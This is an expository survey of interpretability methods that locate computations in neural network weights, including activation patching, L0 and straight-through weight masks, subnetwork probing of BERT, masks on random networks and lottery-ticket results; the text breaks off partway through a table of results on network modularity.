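# Locating computations in a neural network's weights: weight masking and parameter decomposition

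## Weights, activations and the search for the parts that cause a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Much of this work is localisation, which means searching for the parts of a network that cause a given behaviour, such as a language model continuing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers can search two kinds of numbers in the network, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes activations as it runs, and they change from one input to the next.

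Most methods for finding the parts of a network that cause a behaviour intervene on activations. A smaller group works on the weights, either with learned masks that switch individual weights off or, since January 2025, with parameter decomposition, which rewrites the weights as a sum of simple parts. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice of reading weights to 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues published the backpropagation algorithm for training networks and checked their results by inspecting every weight and activation. Nobody can do that by eye for a network with a hundred million weights, so researchers have to decide which parts to single out and how to test them.

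### Layers and transformers

A layer of a neural network takes a list of activations $x$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ (usually adding a constant) and applies a nonlinearity $g$, giving the output $g(Wx)$. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from input $j$ to output $i$. A common nonlinearity is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinearity between them, two layers would be equivalent to a single layer with matrix $W_2W_1$. The nonlinearity also makes the effect of a weight depend on the input. When the sum going into a unit's ReLU is well below zero, the unit outputs zero, and small changes to its incoming weights don't change that output.

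Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each position in the text then has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each later block adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because the blocks pass information to one another by reading from it and adding to it, while the stream itself does no processing.

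An attention head uses four weight matrices to move information between positions. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ determine where the head takes information from. The head multiplies the current position's vector by $W_Q$ and the vectors of the current and earlier positions by $W_K$, takes dot products, and turns these into positive numbers $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what information the head moves. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the sum that a head adds to the stream at position $i$, which is $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ when vectors are written as columns. The literature often calls the numbers $a_{ij}$ "attention weights", but they are activations, because the model computes them afresh for each text.

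An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer computes $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} x)$ at each position separately. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ reads $x$ from the stream, the nonlinearity $g$ acts on each resulting number, and the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ writes back to the stream. The outputs of $g$ are the neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and about 117 million weights.

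### Mediators and activation patching

The vocabulary for testing parts comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. In Judea Pearl's example, a drug for a disease gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects their health both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a neural network, a mediator is a part that transmits an input's effect on the output and that researchers can intervene on.

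Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought the method to language models with a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To find how much of that change passes through a single neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse, set that neuron to the value it takes in the sentence about the man, and recomputed the ratio. The resulting change is the neuron's indirect effect. They did the same with attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

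Mueller and colleagues write the indirect effect in general form as

$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2)),$$

where $m$ is some measure of the output on input $x$, $z$ is the mediator, $z_1$ is the value it takes naturally, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. They then sort the field by its choice of $z$. Full layers are few and quick to test, but each one does so many things that a positive result explains little. Neurons and heads are finer, and an experimenter can still go through them one by one, though many respond to unrelated inputs. Directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons, often match human concepts better. There are infinitely many of them, however, so finding the right ones usually takes an auxiliary model, and that model has errors of its own. Their verdict is that the best mediator depends on one's goals: a coarse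 one may do for locating a behaviour and fail to explain it. They also think that better mediators almost certainly remain to be found. All those that they compare in detail are activations or combinations of activations, and weights come up only in passing.

Researchers usually measure an indirect effect by activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one run with its value from another run, or with a fixed baseline, and measuring the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that activation carries information about the landmark. They repeat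 this for every layer. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the test can find only parts that respond to that difference. Similarly, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will find parts that distinguish the two leaders, but it will miss a part that makes the answer a country, since that part does the same thing in both runs.

The baseline version of patching sets an activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Removing a part this way, fully or partly, is called ablation. Methods that search the weights ablate by scaling weights, or pieces of weight matrices, towards zero.

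Testing parts one at a time can miss important effects, whatever kind of part is tested. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them singly will conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point to real backup heads of this kind, which in one study compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain how single patches can also miss interactions between parts. If part A feeds part B, patching A lets B recompute, while patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither patch produces a state in which A has changed and B holds a value other than the one it would then compute, so both miss any interaction that appears only in such states. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger models, the interaction they predicted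 was over ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both parts together. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. When they measured the interaction between two heads of a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.62%.

### A value or a connection

Suppose a unit computes $h = 2a + 3b$, and $a = b = 1$ on some input, so $h = 5$. Setting the activation $h$ to zero removes both contributions, and if the output changes, something later in the network depends on the value of $h$. Setting only the weight on $b$ to zero leaves $h = 2$, and if the output changes, something later depends on what $b$ contributes to $h$ through that connection. A contribution can also be partly removed. For example, halving the weight on $b$ gives $h = 3.5$.

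Setting $b$ to zero would also give $h = 2$, but it would remove $b$ from every other unit that takes it as input. Path patching, a refinement that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, avoids this by changing $b$ only for one chosen part of the network, and it also gives 2 on this input. A patch sets values for one run at a time, whereas cutting the weight changes the unit to $h = 2a$ on every input, so it returns 8 when $a = 4$. Cutting the weight has no effect on an input where $b$ is already zero, so whether a connection matters depends on both the weight and the input.

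### Neurons, heads and single weights as units

The parts that the architecture supplies, such as neurons, are poor units to test. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network overlaps features so that it can represent or compute more of them than it has dimensions or neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French".

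Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, deliberately produced superposition by training small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, so that most were present in any input, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

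*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the arithmetic with two features in one dimension. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be 0 or 1, and store them as the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$, unless both are 1 and cancel. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, they rarely cancel, and this method recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. The best purely linear reading recovers half, because without the ReLU each feature interferes with the reading of the other even when only one is present.

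It is harder to establish whether large language models work this way, and polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are stored at right angles and the pair is then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition among the field's hypotheses. But either superposition or rotation is enough to make single neurons poor units of analysis.

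Attention heads are little better. According to Mueller and colleagues, they are almost always polysemantic. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which introduced parameter decomposition, cites evidence that one representation can spread over several heads, or even several layers.

A single weight has a different problem, which follows from the linearity of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues (2021) note that one can rotate the stream's coordinates, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing what the model does. This rotation changes the entries of those matrices, so the size of a particular weight depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Single weights may still be worth searching over, since training settles on one set of coordinates, but there is no general reason to expect each weight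 to have a single function.

### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

A rank-one matrix is a better candidate for an elementary piece. It is the outer product of two vectors, $UV^\top$, with the entry $U_iV_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Applied to $x$, it gives $U(V^\top x)$, which is the write vector $U$ multiplied by the dot product of $x$ with the read vector $V$. With $V = (1, 2)$ and $U = (3, 1)$, the input $(1, 1)$ has dot product 3 with $V$, so the output is $(9, 3)$. The input $(2, -1)$ is at right angles to $V$, so the output is zero. Rotating the coordinates changes the numbers in $U$ and $V$, but the matrix still reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

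The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The textbook way to find such a set is singular value decomposition,

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top,$$

in which the read vectors $v_k$ are at right angles to one another, the write vectors $u_k$ likewise, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ give the size of each term. The right angles cap the number of terms. Every write vector has to lie in the space of outputs that $W$ can produce, the dimension of that space is the rank $r$, and it has room for only $r$ mutually perpendicular directions.

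Singular value decomposition returns too few parts for a matrix that stores features in superposition. A matrix that stores five features in two dimensions has two rows and five columns, so its rank is at most two and the decomposition returns at most two parts. Yet the matrix has an obvious split into five rank-one matrices, one per column, each of which reads one feature and writes that feature's direction in the plane. If the five directions form a regular pentagon, the two singular values are equal, so the decomposition does not determine a unique pair of directions. The unit $h = 2a + 3b$ is a smaller example. Its weights form the row $(2, 3)$, which has rank one, so singular value decomposition leaves it whole, whereas the split $(2, 0) + (0, 3)$ separates the contribution of $a$ from that of $b$.

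If the parts don't have to be at right angles, the matrix alone doesn't determine which way of splitting it is right. The row $(2, 3)$, for example, is also $(1, 1) + (1, 2)$, and there are infinitely many other ways to split it. A method that produces more parts than the rank has to choose among the splits by some other standard, and the natural one is how the network behaves on data when parts are removed.

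### Measuring a change in the output

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and research in this field often uses two measures of that output. Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts the text. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, 2.30 if the probability was 0.1, and 0 if the probability was 1. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. If $P$ is the original network's distribution and $Q$ is the altered network's, the KL divergence is $\sum_i P_i \ln (P_i / Q_i)$, which is zero when the two are identical and grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero on tokens that are likely under $P$.

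Loss and KL divergence can lead to different conclusions about the same ablation. Suppose that the original network gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, that the first token is correct, and that after an ablation the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The loss is 0.69 both times, but the KL divergence is 0.42. Loss shows whether the altered network still performs the task, while KL divergence shows whether it still behaves like the original, including its mistakes. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, can lower either measure, so the search for parts becomes an optimisation problem over millions of candidates at once.

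## Learning a mask over frozen weights, 2017 to 2021

A weight mask multiplies each weight of a frozen network by its own number between 0 and 1. When every number is 0 or 1, the mask removes the weights multiplied by 0, and the remaining weights form a subnetwork. To find which weights a task depends on, a researcher can look for a mask that removes as many weights as possible while the network still performs the task.

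A network with $d$ weights has $2^d$ possible masks, which is too many to try. For GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights, that number has about 35 million digits. Testing weights one at a time can miss backups and interactions, as it does with heads. Gradient descent can't optimize the mask directly either, because it makes small changes and each mask value must be 0 or 1.

In 2017 and 2018, machine-learning researchers developed two ways of training such switches, to compress networks or reuse them for new tasks. Interpretability researchers then adopted the methods to study what a network had learned. This use raises the question of whether training a mask finds a computation the network already had or assembles a new one from its weights. The distinction hardly matters for compression.

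### The L0 penalty

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, set out to train networks with as many weights as possible at exactly zero. They did this by penalising the L0 norm, which is the number of non-zero entries in a list. For a network with weights $\phi_i$ and mask values $z_i$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\phi \odot z) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq 0],$$

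where $L$ is the loss, $\phi \odot z$ is the list of products $\phi_i z_i$, and the sum adds 1 for every weight that the mask keeps. The number $\lambda$ is the price of keeping a weight. At $\lambda = 0.01$, for example, it pays to remove a weight if doing so raises the loss by less than 0.01.

A more common penalty, the L1 norm, adds up the absolute values of the entries, so it also shrinks the ones that stay nonzero. The L0 penalty is the same for a weight of 5 as for a weight of 0.001, so it suits the search for a subnetwork, where the remaining weights should keep their trained values.

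The count jumps whenever a weight disappears, so it has no useful gradient. Louizos and colleagues first made each mask value a random gate, which is 1 with probability $\pi_i$ and 0 otherwise. The expected count is then the sum of the $\pi_i$, which is smooth. The expected loss is harder to handle, because computing it exactly would mean averaging over all $2^d$ masks, and we can't tell directly from a single sampled mask how the loss would change if some $\pi_i$ were slightly higher. REINFORCE, a standard estimator, can recover that information from the losses of sampled masks, but its estimates are very noisy. Louizos and colleagues therefore needed a random gate whose value changes smoothly with its parameter and is still exactly 0 much of the time.

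### The hard concrete gate

Their solution, the hard concrete gate, has one trainable parameter $\theta_i$ for each weight (they write it as $\log \alpha_i$). The gate draws a number $U_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and converts it to $\ell_i = \log(U_i/(1-U_i))$, which is negative for draws below 0.5 and positive for draws above. It then computes

$$S_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_i + \ell_i}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z_i = \max\bigl(0, \min(1,\; \gamma + (\zeta - \gamma)\,S_i)\bigr).$$

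Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly $S_i$ concentrates near 0 and 1. The second formula stretches the range to run from $\gamma$, slightly below 0, to $\zeta$, slightly above 1. It then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the result can be exactly 0 or 1.

Louizos and colleagues used $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$. For a weight with $\theta = 0$, three possible draws give the following results.

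| Draw $U$ | $\ell$ | $S$ | After stretching | Mask $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.012 | −0.086 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.988 | 1.086 | 1 |

The probability that the mask is nonzero is $\sigma(\theta - \beta \log(-\gamma/\zeta))$. In this example $\log(0.1/1.1)$ is −2.40, so the probability is $\sigma(1.60)$, or about 0.83. The mask is exactly 0 on about 17% of draws, exactly 1 on another 17%, and between 0 and 1 on the rest. Training shifts these proportions by changing $\theta$. At $\theta = 3$ the mask is exactly 1 on 80% of draws, and at $\theta = -3$ it is exactly 0 on 80%.

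The sum of these probabilities replaces the count in the penalty, and both parts of the objective now have gradients. With $U = 0.5$, raising $\theta$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the mask from 0.5 to about 0.545, and the change in the loss shows which way to move $\theta$. With $U = 0.05$, the same step leaves the mask at 0, so that draw contributes nothing to the gradient of the loss, but training makes many draws and others do contribute. After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the randomness and set the mask to $\sigma(\theta)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma$, again cut off at 0 and 1. The mask is exactly 0 when $\theta$ is below about −2.4 and exactly 1 when it is above about 2.4.

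In their experiments, they trained the weights together with the gates and used one gate per neuron, since removing whole neurons saves more computing time. A network for classifying handwritten digits shrank from 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons to 219 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 100, and misclassified 1.4% of the test images. The gate works just as well on single weights, and researchers have since attached it to the nodes and edges of a network's computational graph.

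### Straight-through masks

Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, kept the hard switch and approximated its gradient. In their method, each weight has a real-valued score, and its mask is 1 if the score is at least 0.005 and 0 otherwise. All scores start at 0.01, so training begins with the complete network. The true gradient of the mask with respect to the score is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. The straight-through estimator ignores the threshold in the backward pass, meaning that it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask and applies it to the score. For the weight $w_{ji}$ that connects input $x_i$ to output $y_j$, this gradient is

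$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ji}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_j}\, w_{ji}\, x_i.$$

Suppose the loss falls by 2 for each unit that $y_j$ rises, the weight is 0.5 and the input is 3. The gradient for the score is then −2 × 0.5 × 3 = −3, so gradient descent raises the score. The formula is the same whether the weight is on or off, so training can restore a removed weight if that would help.

Louizos and colleagues had considered and rejected this estimator because ignoring the threshold biases the gradients. Mallya and colleagues accepted the error, citing earlier work in which such noise acted as a regulariser. They had more trouble with the scale of the gradient, which is proportional to the size of the weight, so scores in layers with small weights change slowly. The Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, improved accuracy by about two percentage points over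 the alternatives.

They wanted to reuse one network for many tasks. They started from VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the 1.3 million photographs of the ImageNet dataset, and trained a mask and a new final layer for each further task. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the masked network had an error rate of 20.99%, against 21.30% when they retrained all the weights and 36.49% when they trained only a final layer. On a dataset of car models, the error rates were 11.87%, 12.49% and 54.66%, in the same order. The mask for the car task removed only 17% of the weights.

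This result makes masks a compact way to store many tasks, since each mask takes one bit per weight. But it also makes it harder to interpret a mask as a description of the original network. VGG-16 had not been trained to tell those car models apart, and a final layer trained on its unmodified features did this poorly, yet switching off a sixth of the weights worked as well as retraining all of them.

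### Subnetwork probing

Interpretability researchers started using masks because of a problem with probing. To find out whether a language model represents some property of text, such as parts of speech, a researcher records the model's activations and trains a small classifier, or probe, to predict the property from them. A probe with many parameters may learn the task by itself, so its success is weak evidence that the model represents the property. But a very simple probe may miss information that the model represents in a complicated way.

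Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, proposed to search for a subnetwork that performs the task, so that the probe removes parts of the model and adds very little. They studied BERT, a Google language model from 2018 with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, which learned by predicting words that its developers had hidden in sentences. They chose three tasks:

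- part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on;
- dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation, such as "dog" being the subject of "barks";
- named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations.

BERT has no output for these tasks, so Cao and colleagues added a small classification head. They trained the head and a hard concrete mask together on 12,541 examples for the first two tasks and 13,862 for the third, leaving BERT's weights frozen. They used the same objective as Louizos and colleagues, except that the penalty is the average probability of a non-zero mask instead of the sum. The penalty weight $\lambda$ stays at zero for the first quarter of training, rises steadily to its maximum over the next half, and stays there for the last quarter. This allows training to find a network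 that performs the task before it starts removing weights.

A gate can also control a group of weights. Cao and colleagues tried nine group sizes, from single weights through neurons (768 weights per gate) to entire matrices, and used the number of gates to measure a probe's complexity. A final mask needs one bit per gate. They counted 72 matrices in the 12 layers of BERT's encoder, so masking whole matrices takes 72 bits, while masking neurons takes about 55,000 and masking single weights about 42 million. For comparison, they trained a conventional probe with one hidden layer and varied its complexity by restricting the rank of its weight matrix.

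The subnetwork probe was more accurate than the conventional probe at every level of complexity, even when each of the conventional probe's real-valued parameters was counted as only one bit. For tagging and parsing, it did well with just 72 bits, whereas the conventional probe's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. These counts measure the information needed to adapt BERT's encoder to the classification head. They leave out the head itself, which both probes train, so a complete parser needs more than 72 bits.

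To find out how much a mask could achieve on a network that had learned nothing, Cao and colleagues also repeated the search on two altered copies of BERT. In one, they reset the encoder to random weights but kept the word embeddings, the vectors that BERT looks up for each token before its first layer. In the other, they reset the embeddings as well. A good probe should score high on the original and low on the copies. The table shows their results for neuron masks, the conventional probe and fine-tuning (training all of the weights). The scores are percentages that measure accuracy for tagging, correct labelled links for parsing, and F1 (which combines precision and recall) for entity recognition.

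| Task and method | Pre-trained BERT | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging: subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Tagging: conventional probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Tagging: fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing: subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing: conventional probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Parsing: fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Entities: subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
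| Entities: conventional probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| Entities: fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the subnetwork probe is better at finding properties that are present and worse at learning tasks by itself. The table clearly supports the first claim, especially for parsing, where the subnetwork probe beats the conventional probe by ten points on pre-trained BERT. The evidence for the second is mainly one comparison, entity recognition with everything reset. With only the encoder reset, the two probes are within about a point of each other on every task, and on tagging the subnetwork probe scores higher on both altered copies.

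A mask also shows where in the network the weights for a task are, which an ordinary probe on the final activations does not. Cao and colleagues raised the maximum penalty as far as they could while keeping accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning, then counted the surviving attention weights in each layer. The tagging subnetwork was in the lowest layers, the parsing subnetwork was higher, and the entity recognition subnetwork was higher still. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a separate classifier on each layer. In the copy with the reset encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers, so the order must come from BERT's training. But the order doesn't show that each subnetwork already existed as a unit, because Mallya and colleagues also found a consistent pattern across layers in masks for tasks that were new to the network. Those masks removed few weights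 in the early layers and more in the later ones.

### Masks in random networks

The main objection to treating a mask as a discovery is that choosing weights can amount to training. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found this while studying the lottery ticket hypothesis, the proposal that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that can be trained alone to match the whole. The usual way to find such a subnetwork is to train the large network, keep the weights that end up largest, and return those to their initial values. Zhou and colleagues noticed that this subnetwork already worked to some extent before retraining. On handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, an untrained network with this mask reached nearly 40%. Their explanation is that the rule mostly removes weights that training was pushing towards zero, so applying the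 mask does part of the training.

They then trained masks directly on random weights that never changed. Gradient descent adjusted each weight's probability of being kept. This gave 95.3% accuracy on the digits and up to 65.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Scaling up the remaining weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones raised these figures to 97.8% and 76.3%. Ordinary training of the same two networks gave 97.7% and 78.3%.

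The masks were hard to train. Zhou and colleagues needed learning rates between 20 and 100, where ordinary training of the same networks used 0.0012 or less with a different optimiser. If the mask values started too low, nearly the whole network was switched off and some networks learned nothing. Cao and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, as their gates needed a learning rate 4,000 times that of the classification head. A mask search can therefore fail because the optimiser got stuck, so a failed search is weak evidence that no good subnetwork exists.

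*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to ImageNet. Its algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score, keeps the weights with the top $k$ per cent of scores in each layer, and updates the scores with straight-through gradients. It selected 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in a random Wide ResNet-50, and the resulting subnetwork classified 73.3% of the images correctly. A trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, has the same accuracy. The full Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% after ordinary training.

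The learned information is in the choice of which weights to keep, and that choice can hold a lot of it. Specifying 30% of 69 million weights takes roughly 60 million bits. In smaller experiments, Ramanujan and colleagues got the best accuracy when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible subnetworks. Widening the random network also improved accuracy when they kept the same number of weights, so the gain came from having more weights to choose from. Choosing between values instead of switching weights off also worked in *Slot Machines* (2021), where picking one of eight fixed random values for each connection gave 98.2% on the handwritten digits.

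*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved that masking a random network can approximate any target network of ReLU layers with bounded weights. If the random network is twice as deep as the target and sufficiently wide, then with high probability some mask makes it match the target to within any chosen error $\epsilon$ on every input of bounded size. The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target and with $1/\epsilon$. The number of weights the mask keeps is within a constant factor of the number in the target.

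The proof builds each target weight out of two random paths. For example, if the target multiplies an input $x$ by 0.3, the mask keeps a random hidden unit whose incoming weight from $x$ is about 0.5 and whose outgoing weight is about 0.6, and removes the unit's other incoming weights. That unit contributes $0.6 \times \text{ReLU}(0.5x)$, which is $0.3x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. A second unit, with weights of about −0.6 and −0.5, contributes $-0.5 \times \text{ReLU}(-0.6x)$, which is $0.3x$ when $x$ is negative and zero otherwise. Together they give $0.3x$ for every $x$. Suitable units are rare, but a wide enough layer is very likely to contain them. The random network has to be twice as deep as the target because each target layer requires two random layers.

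Later proofs reduced the width and covered more architectures. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) approximates each target weight by a sum of several random ones, so the random network need only be wider than the target by a logarithmic factor. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to attention. No mask can turn a single random matrix into an arbitrary one, because a mask can only keep or remove each entry. But an attention head uses its query and key matrices only through their product, and likewise its value and output matrices, so each pair can serve as the two random layers. The result covers transformers without normalisation layers, which excludes BERT and nearly every other language model in use, though it is hard to see why normalisation would stop a masked random network from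 approximating its target.

The theorems are about whether a good mask exists. Malach and colleagues point out that finding the best one is computationally hard in the worst case, but this offers little reassurance, because gradient descent found good masks in both Zhou's and Ramanujan's experiments. The theorems also require the random network to be larger than the target. That offers little reassurance when the network is BERT and the target is a part-of-speech tagger, which may need only a small part of BERT's size.

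### How far the reset-network control answers the objection

Mask training for parsing scored 86.86 on pre-trained BERT, 54.31 with the encoder reset to random weights and 39.84 with everything reset. The data, head and search procedure were the same, so the gap of over 32 points between the first two scores is due to what the encoder learned in training. For parsing, this rules out the simplest version of the objection, that mask training merely builds a parser out of whatever weights it is given.

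For part-of-speech tagging the control is much less favourable, since the subnetwork still reached 87.53 with a reset encoder. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the word embeddings, which they left intact. Most English words have a usual part of speech, so a classifier can label them well without looking at the context. Two other results support this. Fine-tuning the copy with the reset encoder gave only 86.47, so training every weight did no better than the mask. And when Cao and colleagues raised the maximum penalty from 1 to 125, the score with the reset encoder fell only to 86.10, as expected if the random encoder was contributing little. Under the same penalty, the pre-trained model's score fell to 84.86, below the reset copy's score. Although the 87.53 doesn't show that the mask built a tagger in the random encoder, it means that at most six of the 93 points are evidence about BERT's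 encoder. Reporting only the 93 would have greatly overstated what the search had found there.

One limit of the parsing result is that Cao and colleagues used neuron masks, while the striking results on random networks all come from masks on single weights. Malach and colleagues proved that this difference matters, at least for networks with one hidden layer. Masking single weights in a random network of this kind can efficiently imitate a ReLU neuron, but removing whole neurons can't, because it is only as powerful as training the output layer and leaving the hidden layer random. Fine-tuning the copy with the reset encoder gave a parsing score of 79.10, so the training data were enough to build a much better parser than the neuron mask produced. A mask on single weights might have closed some of that gap, so studies that use such masks need their own reset control.

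The choice of random weights also affects accuracy. Ramanujan and colleagues raised the ImageNet accuracy of a masked random ResNet-50 from 61.7% to 68.6% by replacing normally distributed weights with a constant of random sign. The score on one reset network is therefore a lower bound on what masking random weights could achieve.

A large gap is also hard to interpret, because the trained network may already contain the computation, or it may only contain useful pieces that the mask combines in a new way. Mallya and colleagues in effect ran a reset control on the bird dataset with another network, ResNet-50. The error rate was 18.41% with a mask on ImageNet weights and 66.24% with a mask on random weights. This gap is even larger than the one for parsing, yet the ImageNet network had never learned to classify those 200 species. With weights from a network trained to recognise scenes such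 as beaches and bedrooms, the error was 28.50%, so most of the benefit came from training on photographs of any kind. A reset control can therefore show that training made the weights useful for a task, but not that the network learned the task during training.

Limiting the mask is a better defence against this second explanation. A 72-bit mask can keep or remove whole matrices but can't change anything inside them, so if a parser remains, its details probably come from BERT and the classification head. However, the result gives little information about location, since a whole matrix does many things. Masks on single weights give the most precise location but also allow the most freedom to build something new.

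The loss also contributes to the problem. Cao and colleagues trained their masks to match human labels, so nothing in the objective favoured the computations BERT uses to predict words. The same ambiguity affects later work in which the original network fails at the task. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a mask on a sentence pattern that their translation model always got wrong, and accuracy rose from 0% to 57%. That rise could have come from an ability the model had but didn't use, or from the mask learning the pattern from its training data.

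## What masked subnetworks were taken to show, 2020 to 2025

Training a mask shows only that a subnetwork is sufficient for a task, meaning that it can perform the task when the rest of the network is switched off. To test whether the subnetwork is also necessary, a researcher has to remove its weights from the full network, keep everything else, and check whether performance falls.

Tests of sufficiency and necessity can disagree. When a network has backup components, such as attention heads that compensate for one another's loss, each is sufficient for the task but none is necessary. The last layer of a network is necessary for almost every task but can't perform any task on its own. Between 2020 and 2025, several groups used masks to argue that networks divide their work among distinct parts. How well their evidence supports this claim depends largely on which of the two tests they ran.

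### Separate weights for separate operations

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) asked whether ordinary networks specialise, using different weights for different operations, and whether they reuse the same weights when one operation comes up in two places. They trained feedforward networks and LSTMs (networks that process their input over several steps and carry a memory from each step to the next) on arithmetic modulo 100. Then they froze the weights and trained one mask per operation.

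Their gate has a trainable number $l_i$ for each weight and sets the mask to 1 with probability $\sigma(l_i)$ and to 0 otherwise. A straight-through estimator passes gradients to $l_i$. They required binary values because a mask value such as 0.4 would rescale a weight and might change the function that the network computes. Every weight starts with a 0.9 probability of being kept, and a penalty proportional to the sum of the $l_i$ lowers these probabilities.

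To test specialisation, they trained a network to add or multiply two numbers, with an extra input specifying the operation. To test reuse, they trained another to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$ from separate inputs to separate outputs. After finding each mask, they also inverted it to remove the subnetwork and keep the rest of the network. The table gives the feedforward networks' accuracy in per cent. Guessing gives about 1%.

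| Weights kept | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| *Addition, then multiplication* | | |
| Addition mask | 100 | 0 |
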